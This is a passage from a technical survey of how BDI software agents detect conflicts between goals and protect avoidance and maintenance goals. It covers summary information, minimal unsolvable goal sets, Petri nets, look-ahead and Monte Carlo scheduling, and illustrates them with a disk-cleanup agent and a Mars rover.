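Even if the test caught Delete, suspension would not solve the problem. The file needs permanent protection, whereas the rover needs to stay at A only until it has its sample. The disk-space goal would therefore stay suspended while Compress went unused. Winikoff considers steering the choice of plan instead, but doubts that this would do much to prevent resource shortages, because an agent typically has few applicable plans. Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk mention two further responses in *A unified interaction-aware goal framework*: dropping a goal, or adopting a new one that restores a condition another goal needs. For example, if the agent adopted the goal of having a tape copy, it could then delete the file safely.

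The test also checks only the next action. If the next step is a subgoal for which the agent has not yet chosen a plan, the set of next actions is empty, and the test detects no interference. The agent may then carry out part of a plan before discovering that it can't finish safely. The framework also relies on the programmer to specify the in-conditions, so an agent can't protect a condition the programmer left out. Winikoff left implementing and evaluating the framework to future work.

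### Finding goals that no plan can satisfy together

A program has to reason about all plans at once to establish a goal-level conflict. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, do this for oversubscription planning, in which an agent has more goals than it can achieve. Some goals are hard, meaning every plan must achieve them, and the rest are soft. The plan space Π contains every sequence of actions that achieves the hard goals within a limit on total cost.

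A plan property is anything that is either true or false of a plan, such as "the package arrives" or "the plan doesn't use this road". Property p *excludes* property q if no plan in Π satisfies both. Eifler and colleagues write this as

Π ⊨ p ⇒ not-q,

and they allow a set of properties on either side. In their example, a truck with 13 units of fuel can deliver any two of three packages but not all three. Delivering the first package therefore excludes delivering both of the others. With 16 units of fuel, the exclusion disappears. It was never a logical relation between the goals, only a fact about what this truck could do.

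Listing every exclusion separately would be repetitive, so Eifler and colleagues compute *minimal unsolvable goal subsets*. These are sets of properties that no plan satisfies together, but every smaller subset has a plan that satisfies it. The three deliveries form one such set. However we divide the set in two, a plan that achieves everything in one part must miss something in the other.

In the disk example, consider three properties: "disk use falls below 90%", "paper.tex is never lost" and "the plan doesn't use the tape drive". While Compress is available, one plan satisfies all three. Without Compress, they form a minimal unsolvable set. Archive-then-delete satisfies the first two, Delete satisfies the first and third, and doing nothing satisfies the last two. If the owner asks why the agent plans to use the tape drive, the answer is that otherwise the disk stays too full or the file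 is lost. Once the tape drive breaks, the first two properties form an unsolvable set on their own, which is the goal-level conflict in the last row of the table above.

These sets also help show which goals to give up. A group of goals is achievable exactly when it contains no minimal unsolvable set, so at least one goal from each set has to go. In one of the paper's examples, a rover that takes a certain image can't collect a soil sample or a rock sample. Giving up the image resolves both conflicts, while giving up one sample resolves only one.

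The original method covered facts that are true at the end of a plan and questions about which actions the plan used. That isn't enough for avoidance goals in general, because a plan might expose salaries.txt and hide it again before the end. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues therefore add properties in temporal logic, which can express "never x", in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*. Their program translates each formula into an automaton, a small machine that follows the plan step by step and records at the end whether the formula was true.

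### How much computation this takes

The simplest algorithm starts with the full set of soft goals and uses a planner to check whether any plan achieves them all. If none does, the algorithm removes each goal in turn and checks again. An unsolvable set is minimal if it becomes solvable whichever goal the algorithm removes. Another version starts from the empty set and adds goals. In the worst case, the number of planner calls in both versions grows exponentially with the number of goals, since ten goals have 1,024 subsets.

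Eifler and colleagues tested these algorithms on 1,517 tasks from 45 planning domains, with 30 minutes for each task. They set the cost limit to 25%, 50% or 75% of the lowest known cost of a plan for all the goals. For comparison, they ran a standard planner that searched for a lowest-cost plan without a cost limit. The best version of their method solved at least as many tasks as this planner in 37 domains at the tightest limit, 25 at the middle one and 16 at the loosest. A looser limit makes the problem harder because there are more states to search.

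The later paper avoids calling the planner separately for every subset of goals. One of its algorithms computes a compact representation of all states reachable within the cost limit, then checks each subset against it. Another searches the states once, recording the largest sets of goals achieved so far and skipping states that can't lead to anything new. The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 1,517.

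| Cost limit | Better of two earlier versions | Compact representation | Single search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,026 | 1,152 | 1,189 |
| 50% | 690 | 866 | 917 |
| 75% | 522 | 729 | 745 |

The compact representation did best on 1,600 other tasks, which had properties about which actions a plan uses. At the tightest limit, it solved 1,533 tasks, compared with 901 for the earlier method.

Temporal properties are harder to analyze. On larger tasks from four domains, with temporal properties that the original method could not express, the program solved 31 tasks with one property to analyze, 14 with five, and 8 with ten. A designer with a handful of avoidance goals might get an answer, but one with a separate goal for each of a thousand files probably would not. If the program runs out of time, the goals may still be compatible.

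Someone who wants to know only what "never lose paper.tex" excludes can save computation by making it a hard goal and computing the minimal unsolvable sets among the remaining properties.

### Whether the explanations help people

Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built a tool in which a user chooses properties to enforce, receives a plan, and revises the choice. The user can ask why the plan lacks some property, and the tool lists what the user would have to give up to get it. In a preliminary study, six planning researchers used the tool to plan deliveries. Each property was worth between one and three points, and the researchers had up to ten attempts to find a high-scoring plan. The three who could ask questions all reached 9 points, in an average of 6.3 attempts. Of the three who could not, one gave up early and the other two averaged 8.5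 points after using all ten attempts. With so few people, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues ran a larger study with paid volunteers recruited online. It covered three problems: planning a parent's afternoon of errands and lessons, delivering packages with limited fuel, and scheduling a Mars rover's work. Each problem had 40 participants, 20 with access to explanations and 20 without, and many people took part in more than one problem. Participants earned a bonus for high-scoring plans.

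The explanations helped most with the parent's afternoon, the most familiar problem. In the delivery problem, people with explanations had higher average scores after the first 12 minutes. In the rover problem, they were ahead only during the first 21 minutes, although the advantage was larger among people who had used the tool before. Participants rated the explanations at an average of at least 5.5 out of 7 for every problem. People who asked more questions tended to score higher, but the correlations were weak (about 0.3) and not statistically significant.

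The study's exclusions probably favor the group with explanations. The researchers excluded 11 people from that group because they never asked a question, but only two from the other group, for not completing the study meaningfully. People who ignore a help feature may also be less persistent in general, and similar people remained in the group without explanations. The result is still plausible, especially since seven participants without explanations said they wanted to know which properties conflicted.

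Another participant wanted to know why certain properties could not work together. A minimal unsolvable set doesn't include the reason. The disk's owner can learn from it that no plan both frees the disk and keeps paper.tex safe, but not that this is because the tape drive is broken.

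## Summarising the effects and resource needs of a plan library

When a BDI agent adopts a goal, it has not yet chosen the plans it will use, but the plan library limits what it could do. A tool can therefore go through the goal's tree in advance and list the effects that pursuing the goal must or might have. The agent can then compare this list with what its other goals need, which takes much less work than searching the whole tree each time.

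Clement and Durfee, in *Theory for Coordinating Concurrent Hierarchical Planning Agents Using Summary Information*, developed such lists for groups of agents that must coordinate their plans. The lists contain the preconditions and effects that must or may apply once an agent has worked out an abstract plan in detail. Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003), in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, adapted the idea to a single BDI agent with several goals. Their method handles only achievement goals. It detects when a plan for one goal would undo something that another goal still needs, and delays the plan until it would no longer interfere. The summaries are also useful for avoidance goals, although delaying a plan usually doesn't help with those.

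### Conditions that a goal still needs

In-conditions must stay true while a plan runs, but some other conditions must last from one step to a later one. For example, a Mars rover drives to location A so that it can analyze the soil there, which makes "the rover is at A" a preparatory effect of the drive. A dependency link connects the drive to the analysis and protects this effect until the analysis starts. Without the link, a plan for another goal could send the rover to location B before it begins the analysis. *Reasoning about Goal-Plan Trees in Autonomous Agents* (Shaw, 2010) describes the worst case, in which the rover drives back and forth between two locations until it runs out of energy, without taking a sample at either.

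In the disk example, Archive-then-delete needs a dependency link between its two steps. The deletion is safe only because the agent has already copied paper.tex to tape. If a plan for another goal wiped the tape between those steps, the deletion would destroy the last copy.

### Combining steps and merging alternatives

The tool builds the summaries from the bottom of the goal-plan tree upward. A definite effect occurs however the agent achieves the goal, while a potential effect occurs with only some ways of achieving it. The tool needs two operators because an agent has to carry out every part of a plan but only one of the plans for a goal.

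Let D be the set of definite effects and P the set of potential effects. If a plan has parts s₁, …, sₖ, with the plan's own effects counting as one of the parts, then

D(plan) = D(s₁) ∪ … ∪ D(sₖ)

P(plan) = (P(s₁) ∪ … ∪ P(sₖ)) \ D(plan).

If a goal has alternative plans p₁, …, pₘ, then

D(goal) = D(p₁) ∩ … ∩ D(pₘ)

P(goal) = (D(p₁) ∪ P(p₁) ∪ … ∪ D(pₘ) ∪ P(pₘ)) \ D(goal).

The first operator collects the definite effects of all the parts. The second marks an effect as definite only if it is definite in every alternative, and marks all other effects as potential.

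For example, the rover has two plans for sending its results to the lander: it can transmit from where it is, or drive closer first. Both plans send the results, so "results sent" is a definite effect of this subgoal. Only the second plan moves the rover away from A, so "the rover is not at A" is a potential effect. One level up, the plan for the whole experiment definitely takes the rover to A, analyzes the soil and sends the results, and it potentially takes the rover away again. If another experiment needs the rover to stay at A, the agent can see that the two experiments might interfere but don't have to.

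"Definite" can have two meanings here. Yao, de Silva and Logan, in *Reasoning about the Executability of Goal-Plan Trees*, point out that Thangarajah and colleagues include effects that occur at any stage, even if a later step undoes them. Clement and Durfee include only effects that still hold at the end. The broader meaning is right for an avoidance goal, because a summary of final effects would omit a temporary violation.

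If a definite effect of an achievement goal violates an avoidance goal, every plan for that goal in the library violates it, and the conflict is at the goal level. But even without such an effect, there may be no safe plan. Suppose an agent must not reveal salaries.txt to outsiders, and it has two plans for sharing the company's budget. One makes the file public, and the other emails it to a list that includes outsiders. Because the plans reveal the file through different effects, the summary lists both effects as potential rather than definite, even though the agent can't share the budget without revealing the salaries.

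### The summary for the disk-space goal

Applying the two operators to the disk example gives the following summary.

| Goal or plan | Definite effects | Potential effects |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | disk use below 90%; paper.tex not on disk | none |
| Archive-then-delete | disk use below 90%; paper.tex on tape; paper.tex not on disk | none |
| Compress | disk use below 90%; paper.tex compressed | none |
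| Disk-space goal | disk use below 90% | paper.tex not on disk; paper.tex on tape; paper.tex compressed |

The last row shows that the agent can adopt the disk-space goal but may need to choose its plan carefully, because at least one plan removes paper.tex from the disk. Looking one level down, the agent finds this effect in both Delete and Archive-then-delete.

The avoidance goal requires the file to be on tape or on the disk. The file currently has no tape copy, so an agent that checks each effect separately will conclude that removing the file from the disk would lose it. That conclusion is correct for Delete but wrong for Archive-then-delete.

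The agent can't clear Archive-then-delete just because "paper.tex on tape" is in the same set, since the set doesn't record the order of the effects. A plan that reads the file into memory, deletes it from the disk, and then writes it from memory to tape has the same definite effects as Archive-then-delete. But for a while the file is neither on the disk nor on tape, and a power cut during that time would destroy it.

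The summary for the goal also doesn't record which effects come from the same plan. A library containing only Delete and a plan that compresses the file on the disk and copies it to tape would have the same summary for the disk-space goal as the original library. But the original has a plan that both removes the file and copies it to tape, while in this library only Delete removes the file.

The definitions by Yao and colleagues partly account for the order of steps. Their summary of a plan includes each step's effects that no later step might undo, so all the definite effects in it hold together at the end. For Archive-then-delete, the summary shows that the file ends up on tape, which removes the false alarm. However, the plan that goes through memory has the same summary, so the agent would miss the temporary loss. When Yao and colleagues merge alternative plans, the summary again fails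 to show which effects occur together.

A programmer could avoid the problem by making "paper.tex lost" an effect of Delete but not of Archive-then-delete. This works as long as each plan contains its own deletion step. If both plans share a subgoal for removing files, a single description of that subgoal has to cover both plans, even though the deletion is harmful in only one. The programmer also has to work out in advance which plans lose the file, which is what the detection method was supposed to do.

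The false alarm does little harm here, because the agent can use Compress. But if the compression program is missing, the agent will refuse to free the disk even though it has a safe plan. It can avoid this mistake by checking a plan step by step after an alarm, instead of rejecting the plan outright.

### Guarding conditions while the agent runs

The tool can compute the summaries before the agent runs, but the set of conditions that need protection changes during execution. The agent therefore maintains a set of guarded conditions. It adds an in-condition when the plan that needs it starts, and removes it when that plan ends. It adds a preparatory effect when a step produces it, and removes it when the plan that depends on it starts.

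Before adopting a goal, the agent compares the goal's summary with the guarded conditions and with the summaries of its current goals. There are three possible results:

- If no definite or potential effect conflicts with anything, the goal is safe to adopt.
- If a definite effect conflicts, the agent suspends the new goal until it is safe.
- If only a potential effect conflicts, the agent can adopt the goal and deal with the conflict when it chooses plans.

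The agent also checks each plan before starting it. If the plan would make a guarded condition false, the agent waits until the condition no longer needs protection.

This can cause a deadlock, with two goals waiting for each other. Suppose a rover has to warm its drill before drilling a rock and align its camera before taking a panorama. Drilling would shake the camera out of alignment, and the panorama would use so much power that the drill would cool down. Once the rover has warmed the drill and aligned the camera, it has to protect both conditions, so it can't do either task until it has done the other.

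To prevent this, before the agent creates a condition that it will have to protect, it checks the effects of both the preparatory step and the plan that needs the condition. If the camera is already aligned, the rover detects that drilling would disturb the alignment, so it takes the panorama before warming the drill.

### Entering an avoidance goal as a permanent in-condition

A designer could try to protect paper.tex by adding a goal that never ends, with the in-condition that the file is on tape or on the disk. A dependency link wouldn't be enough, because it protects only what an earlier step of a plan has produced. The file existed from the start, as do many of the things that avoidance goals protect.

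With the permanent in-condition, the agent can detect that Delete is harmful before running it. But under the rule "wait until the plan is compatible", the agent waits forever because the avoidance goal never ends. Suspension in Winikoff's framework has the same flaw. The look-ahead doesn't help either, since no ordering of the agent's goals puts Delete after the avoidance goal ends.

The agent should therefore choose another plan. It can reject every plan with a definite effect that violates the avoidance goal. If only a plan's potential effects violate the goal, the agent can start the plan but has to repeat the check at each subgoal. It may still discover halfway through that every way of completing the plan violates the goal, as with the two ways of sharing the budget.

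For a single avoidance goal, a designer can remove this risk with a simpler summary. The designer marks each plan at the bottom of the tree as harmful or harmless. A goal has a safe route if at least one of its plans does, and a plan has a safe route if its own actions are harmless and all of its subgoals have safe routes. This summary shows that the budget goal has no safe route, because it tracks the violation instead of the separate effects that cause it. But the tool has to repeat the calculation for each avoidance goal, and it still can't account for one step changing whether another is harmful.

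Waiting is still useful if another goal will change the situation. For example, if Backup will make Delete safe, the agent can check Delete again once Backup has finished.

An agent can also change its goals. In *A Soft COP Model for Goal Deliberation in a BDI Agent*, Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith treat the summaries as one source of information for deciding which goals to pursue. In their example, someone who wants to attend a conference but can't afford the trip could shorten another trip, cancel a laptop purchase or apply for a grant. They also discuss dropping an existing goal, so a designer would need to prevent the agent from dropping the avoidance goal whenever it conflicted with another goal. Other extensions use the summaries to look ahead for maintenance goals, or search for a safe order of steps, as the next section explains.

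### Adding up resources

Several actions can together violate an avoidance goal that none of them violates alone. For example, a rover that must never run out of power may have enough for any one of its trips but not for all of them. A list of effects such as "the rover is at A" can't show this, so a tool has to add up quantities such as the power each trip uses.

*Avoiding Resource Conflicts in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Winikoff and colleagues, 2002) summarises resources in much the same way as effects. As Shaw explains, it distinguishes resources that the agent uses up, such as energy, from those it can reuse, such as a communication channel. The summaries list the resources a goal necessarily requires and those it may require, depending on which plans the agent chooses.

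In an example with invented numbers, a rover has 100 units of energy and two experiments to run. For each one, it has to drive to a location, analyze the soil and send the results, either directly or after driving closer to the lander.

| Energy needed | Experiment at A | Experiment at B |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the location | 20 | 25 |
| Analyze the soil | 10 | 10 |
| Transmit directly | 15 | 15 |
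| Drive closer, then transmit | 30 | 35 |
| Necessary in total | 45 | 50 |
| Most it could need | 60 | 70 |

The tool adds the requirements of all the steps in a plan. Where the rover has a choice, the tool uses the smaller amount to calculate the necessary requirement and the larger amount to calculate the possible requirement. The experiment at A therefore requires 45 units and may require another 15.

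Together the experiments need between 95 and 130 units. With 130 or more, the rover can choose any of the plans. With fewer than 95, it can't do both experiments. With 100, it can do both only if it transmits directly each time, since driving closer even once brings the total to at least 110. If someone then asks for a third experiment that needs at least 10 units, the rover can refuse, because all three would need at least 105.

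When the available resources cover a goal's minimum need but not its maximum, Shaw notes that a bold agent may adopt the goal and watch for signs of an actual shortage. That is reasonable if running short only means abandoning an experiment. If the rover must never run out of power, it should adopt the goal only if it also restricts itself to plans that fit within the power available.

Reusable resources are easier to manage. Two steps can share a communication channel if one waits for the other to finish, so a plan that uses the channel in each of ten steps still needs only one. But waiting doesn't restore energy unless the rover can recharge, so an agent without enough energy has to choose a different plan or give up a goal, as with a permanent in-condition.

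Resource summaries can also lose information about which quantities belong to the same plan. Suppose direct transmission takes 15 units of energy and 40 minutes, while driving closer takes 30 units and 10 minutes. If the tool minimizes each resource separately, it reports that sending the results needs at least 15 units and 10 minutes. But a rover with 20 units and 20 minutes left can't use either plan. This error is the opposite of the false alarm about Archive-then-delete, because the summary makes an impossible goal look achievable.

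In *Continuous Refinement of Agent Resource Estimates*, Morley, Myers and Yorke-Smith describe a method that computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on resource needs and updates them as the agent works. For example, once the rover has committed to transmitting directly from A, the upper bound for this experiment falls from 60 units to 45, and the agent can use the other 15 for something else. According to Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, the method also accounts for a task's parameters, which matters when the energy for a drive depends on its length.

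### The cost of checking in X-JACK

Thangarajah and Padgham added these checks to JACK, a commercial platform for BDI agents, and compared the extended system, X-JACK, with the original. Shaw describes experiments with two goal-plan trees, one with two levels and four plans, the other with five levels and 12 plans. The experimenters varied how many goals the agent pursued at once and how much the goals interacted or competed for resources.

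X-JACK achieved more goals than JACK in tests of both interference and resource shortages. The benefit was statistically significant even when the goals interacted relatively little. Shaw reports that the reasoning added at most half a second of computation, and that the average running time was 3 seconds with the reasoning and 1.2 seconds without it. The difference is larger than half a second partly because X-JACK completed more goals.

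This is good evidence that the checks are practical for small libraries. But the 12-plan tree is much smaller than a complex application's library would be, and the published tests covered each type of reasoning separately. Shaw suggests that the different types could conflict, for example if one plan would exhaust a resource and the only alternative would interfere with another goal. The experiments counted achieved goals, so they don't measure how often the checks would prevent an agent from violating an avoidance goal.

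### How quickly summaries grow

Shaw and Bordini, in *Towards Alternative Approaches to Reasoning About Goals*, object that the amount of summary information could grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans. For example, if every goal has two plans and every plan has two subgoals, each level of the tree has four times as many plans as the one above it. A tree with one level of plans contains two plans, while a tree with five levels contains 682, and each plan needs a summary.

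However, the growth is exponential in the depth of the tree, not in the number of plans the programmer wrote. A set of effects can't contain more facts than appear in the plans below it, and it will contain far fewer if many plans have the same effects. A tool can also compute the summaries before the agent runs, and Shaw accepts that this may make the computation worthwhile.

Clement and Durfee (2000) showed that, even though summaries grow, coordinating plans at higher levels of a hierarchy still takes exponentially less computation than coordinating them at lower levels. In one domain, search methods that used the summaries greatly outperformed a standard method that didn't. Shaw reports that the standard method ran out of memory after the first five problems, while the new method solved more before it also ran out.

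Much of the saving comes from ignoring details that can't matter. *Top-Down Hierarchical Planning and Coordination* describes a search that starts with summaries of the agents' top-level plans. It checks whether the plans are free of conflict however the agents carry them out, and whether they have a conflict that no choice or ordering can resolve. The search needs to examine the plans more closely only when neither is true. This works best when conflicts are rare. If nearly every goal could interfere with every other, the agents have to work through most of the details anyway.

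In *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008) studied whether an agent can choose and order its plans so that it achieves all of its top-level goals, meets every plan's conditions and doesn't run out of resources. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so a program can check a proposed schedule quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

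The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a goal-plan tree. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

(a or b or c) and (not-a or not-b or c).

Each bracket becomes a subgoal, and each item inside it becomes a plan for that subgoal. The plans for "a" and "not-a" both need the only unit of resource a and use it up, so the agent can't treat a as true in one bracket and false in the other. It can achieve both subgoals by running a plan for c once. A method that could always find a schedule quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

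Summaries are fast because they settle only the easy cases of this problem and label the rest as potential conflicts. To reduce false alarms, an agent has to spend more time on the remaining cases.

### Petri nets and constraints

Shaw and Bordini tried to avoid summaries by translating the goal-plan tree into a Petri net. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. A transition can fire only if every place leading into it has a token. It then removes a token from each of those places and adds one to each place it leads to.

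In Shaw and Bordini's translation to a Petri net, goals are places, and each action in a plan is a transition to a new place. When an action produces an effect that a later plan needs, another transition marks the effect as protected. Any plan that would change the effect must wait until a further transition removes the protection. The agent can simulate the net to check whether it can achieve a new goal along with its existing ones.

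One set of tests used 20 goals that started at random times, each with a tree of 25 plans. The goals stored values in shared variables and read them later, and a goal failed if another had changed its value in the meantime. Another set simulated a Mars rover with 10, 20 or 30 goals at different locations. With the Petri-net reasoning, the agent achieved all of its goals in every test. The table shows how an agent without it performed.

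| Test | Goals achieved without reasoning |
|---|---|
| Shared variables, frequent and long-lasting conflicts | 21% |
| Shared variables, fewer conflicts of random length | 46% |
| Mars rover | 75% |
| Mars rover that could also combine similar steps | 67% with 10 goals, falling to 54% with 30 |

These tests show how much damage interference can do when an agent ignores it. They don't show that Petri nets work better than summaries, because the comparison agent used neither. Shaw and Bordini designed the goals to interfere, so the difference between the agents would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

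Shaw and colleagues later extended the method to resources, which required summaries of the least and the most that each goal could need. In a test with 30 goals and five types of resource, the agent using these summaries started only the goals it had enough resources for, and it completed all of them. The comparison agent started every goal and wasted resources on those it couldn't finish. When resources were low or moderately scarce, the agent using summaries achieved 36–96% more goals in about the same time.

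Shaw and Bordini used constraints instead in *An Alternative Approach for Reasoning about the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*. Their program lists each plan's subgoals, preconditions, effects and resource needs. It then identifies pairs of plans in which the first produces something the second needs. If a third plan could undo that effect, the program requires it to run before or after both of them. A constraint solver then looks for an order that meets all these requirements.

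Shaw compared the two methods on deep, broad and mixed trees. When interference was the only problem, both achieved every goal. The Petri nets were faster on the deep and broad trees, even counting the time to load them. When resources were scarce, the constraint method achieved more goals on the broad and mixed trees.

The largest tests used goals with more than 100 plans each. With 20 such goals and plentiful resources, the Petri-net method achieved all 20 and the constraint method achieved 17. The Petri net ran in seconds, but importing and saving it took about half an hour, and at 50 goals the simulator couldn't load the net. The constraint method handled 75 goals but took more than nine hours, and Shaw predicted that 100 goals would take about 24 hours.

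A designer could wait nine hours for a check before releasing an agent, but that is too long for a running agent. Neither method can automatically reuse its earlier work when someone adds a goal or changes a plan, so the designer has to edit the model by hand or generate it again. Both also assume that plans always have their intended effects. If copying paper.tex to tape fails and the agent doesn't notice, it will still lose the file when it carries out the deletion, even though the copy was ordered first.

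Like the 2003 method, both alternatives deal with achievement goals. They protect an effect between the plan that produces it and the plan that needs it, so neither automatically protects a file that already exists. With the constraint method, a designer could add a dummy plan at the start that "produces" the file and another at the end that "needs" it. The solver would then exclude every plan that removes the file from the disk, including Archive-then-delete.

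## Predicting a violation before it happens

An agent that is already running has more information than a summary of its goals provides. It has chosen some of its plans, and it knows how much power it has left and which files have copies, so it can work out what will happen if it continues.

*On proactivity and maintenance goals* (Duff, Harland and Thangarajah, 2006) contrasts predicting a violation with waiting for one and then repairing it. *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reuses the earlier paper's scenario, in which a Mars rover visits locations on a grid and must not run out of power. A reactive rover returns to its depot when the battery falls to a set level. A proactive rover estimates how much power the next trip will take and recharges first if the battery would get too low on the way.

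Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rover is two moves from the depot with 24 units of power, and that each move uses one unit. Its next location is 12 moves farther out. A reactive rover that returns to recharge when its power falls to 20 units sets off, turns back after four moves, and reaches the depot after ten moves in total without having visited the location. A proactive rover calculates that it would arrive at the location with 12 units, too few for the 14 moves back to the depot, so it recharges first, which takes only two moves.

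The threshold also has to be set cautiously. Wu and colleagues explain that an agent that can't predict its power use needs enough in reserve to get back from wherever it is, while one that can predict it needs only to keep the battery above zero. A threshold doesn't help with paper.tex, because a file is lost all at once, with no earlier stage to serve as a warning.

*Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* bases its definition of a maintenance goal on *Maintenance Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Duff, Thangarajah and Harland, 2014). The goal consists of a condition to maintain, a success condition and a failure condition. The designer separately supplies a look-ahead mechanism, which predicts when the maintained condition will become false unless the agent acts. The same goal can therefore be proactive in one agent and reactive in another, and the goal's formula doesn't show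 which it is.

Duff and colleagues based their predictions on summaries of the kind described in the previous section. According to Wu and colleagues, Duff's group also assumed that preventive measures do not interact with the agent's other intentions. That is a strong assumption. In the disk example, the agent would naturally prevent the loss of paper.tex by copying it to tape before deleting it. But if the tape holds the only copy of another file, the backup program could overwrite that file.

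### How far ahead to look

An agent can check its next action by computing the states that could follow. Hindriks and colleagues (2009) sketch such a procedure in *Agent programming with temporally extended goals*. As Yao and colleagues describe it, the agent uses a bounded look-ahead to choose between the actions its program allows. A bounded look-ahead covers a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. In a simple version, the agent rejects an action if every continuation within the horizon violates the goal.

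For Delete, a horizon of one step is enough, because the deletion itself loses the file. A longer horizon is needed when an action makes a violation inevitable without causing it at once. Suppose the rover uses one unit of power at every step, even when it waits. It is eight moves from the depot and has nine units left. If it moves one step farther away, it will be nine moves from the depot with only eight units, too few to get back. But an agent that looks five steps ahead predicts that the battery will still have four units, so it accepts the move. By the time the agent can predict an empty battery, the rover is too far from the depot to return.

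The horizon has to reach from the last moment when the agent can still prevent the violation to the violation itself. That is nine steps here, and a designer often won't know the number in advance. The number of sequences to check also grows quickly with the horizon. With four possible moves at each step, there are 1,024 sequences of five moves and more than a million sequences of ten.

Alternatively, the designer can choose a condition that fails earlier, such as requiring the rover to always have enough charge to reach the depot. The bad move violates this condition immediately, so a horizon of one step catches it. This works well for batteries because the charge needed to get back is easy to calculate. For many other goals, the main difficulty is finding the point after which a violation can no longer be avoided.

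### Sampling the ways to continue

An agent with several intentions has to consider the order of their steps as well as the choice of plans. *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents* (Yao and Logan, 2016) gives the example of a rover that has to analyze a rock and upload an image. Its plan for the rock is to collect a sample and then analyze it. The rover must be in position to collect the sample, and analyzing it overwrites the rover's data buffer. Its plan for the image is to compress it and then transmit it. The image must be in the buffer to be compressed, and the rover must turn out of position to transmit it.

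If the rover finishes with the rock first, it overwrites the image, and if it finishes with the image first, it is no longer in position to collect the sample. To achieve both goals, it must collect the sample and compress the image before taking either of the remaining steps. Four of the six possible orders do this, but a scheduler that treats each plan as a single block considers only the other two.

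Six orders are easy to check one by one. For larger problems, Yao and Logan use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all. Their scheduler, called SA, builds a tree whose root is the present situation. Every other node stands for a sequence of steps from the agent's intentions, together with the state it leads to. The scheduler repeats four operations:

1. *Selection*: it follows the most promising branch from the root to a node that it has not yet expanded.
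2. *Expansion*: it adds a child to this node for each step that some intention could take next.
3. *Simulation*: it picks one of the new children at random and continues from there with random steps until it has achieved every goal or no step is possible. It does this several times and keeps the best result.
4. *Back-propagation*: it passes this result up to every node on the path to the root.

To decide which child is most promising, the basic form of the method compares the values of

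x̄ + C √(ln N / n),

where x̄ is the average result from that child, n is the number of times the search has visited it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and C is a constant. The first term favors branches that have done well, and the second favors branches that the search has hardly tried. The version for problems with a single decision-maker, which SA uses, adds a term for branches whose results vary widely.

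When the search runs out of budget, the agent takes the first step of the best branch, then searches again from the new situation. Yao and Logan report that SA outperformed several other schedulers, including one based on summaries, in the number of goals achieved, the evenness of completion times, or both.

Simulation also avoids a weakness of summaries because it runs the steps in order and tracks the state. When Archive-then-delete reaches its second step, paper.tex is already on tape, so simulation raises no false alarm. It would also detect a plan that loses the file only briefly.

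### Reactive and proactive scheduling of a battery

Wu and colleagues extended SA to maintenance goals as SAM. Each maintenance goal comes with plans that restore its condition. In the reactive variant, the search includes these plans only after the condition has failed, and even then the agent may continue with its other goals. In the proactive variant, the search can include them at any time. Both variants interleave the restoring plan with the agent's other intentions, so the search covers interactions that the earlier method assumed did not occur.

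They compared SAM with the two methods from 2006 on a 20 by 20 grid. The rover started at a depot in the center with a battery of 40 units and had to visit between one and 15 randomly placed locations. For each decision, SAM ran 100 search iterations with ten simulations in each. The table ranks the methods by the average battery power each used over 100 runs.

| Rank (least power first) | Method | Condition to maintain |
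|---|---|---|
| 1 | SAM, proactive | more power than the rover needs to reach the depot |
| 2 | SAM, reactive | more than 20 units |
| 3 | Duff and colleagues, proactive | more power than the rover needs to reach the depot |
| 4 | Duff and colleagues, reactive | more than 20 units |

The lowest safe fixed threshold is 20, because the farthest corner of the grid is 20 moves from the depot, but this is far too high for most of the grid. A rover that is six moves from the depot when its battery reaches 20 can still visit a location four moves farther out and return with six units left. Under the reactive rule from 2006, it returns immediately instead.

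All four methods visited every location, so the experiment measures how efficiently the rover stayed safe, not how often prediction prevents a failure. Wu and colleagues attribute the lead over the older proactive method partly to SAM's search, which can merge actions that several intentions share, and the lead grew as the rover had more locations to visit. The two variants of SAM use the same search, so comparing them gives better evidence for prediction. But the proactive variant had a less cautious condition as well as more freedom to act early, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction.

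A battery is also an easy case, because the rover can recharge it. SA scores a simulation mainly by the number of goals achieved. On that measure alone, Delete would score as well as Archive-then-delete, because the action that loses the file also frees the disk. To protect something irreplaceable, the search has to lower a simulation's score for the violation.

### Scoring a violation with a reward machine

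Yao and colleagues supply this penalty with a reward machine, a small automaton that changes state when certain events occur and gives a reward with each change. It has a set of states U, an initial state, a set of events Σ, and two functions. The function δ(u, σ) gives the next state when event σ occurs in state u, and r(u, σ) gives the reward, which can be negative or minus infinity. A program can generate the machine from a temporal formula.

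For the goal "reach cell (x, y) without entering a hole", written *not-hole U at(x, y)*, the machine starts in state u₀.

| Event in u₀ | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| the rover is neither at the cell nor in a hole | u₀ | 0 |
| the rover is at the cell | u₁ (achieved) | 1 |
| the rover is in a hole | u₂ (violated) | −∞ |

The machine for "never let the battery run empty" is even simpler. It stays in its first state and gives no reward while the battery has charge. If the battery runs empty, the machine moves to a second state and gives a penalty. A machine for the safety of paper.tex would work the same way, but losing the file would trigger the move and the penalty.

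The agent attaches a reward machine to each goal and subgoal and updates all of them after every observation, including those of suspended goals, so one return to base by the rover counts toward every goal that requires it. The machines also replace the goal-plan tree, which poorly represents goals whose steps can be done in any order. If a single goal were to visit 15 places in any order, a tree that listed every order would have to include about 1.3 trillion. A reward machine only has to record which places the rover has visited, and there are 32,768 possible combinations.

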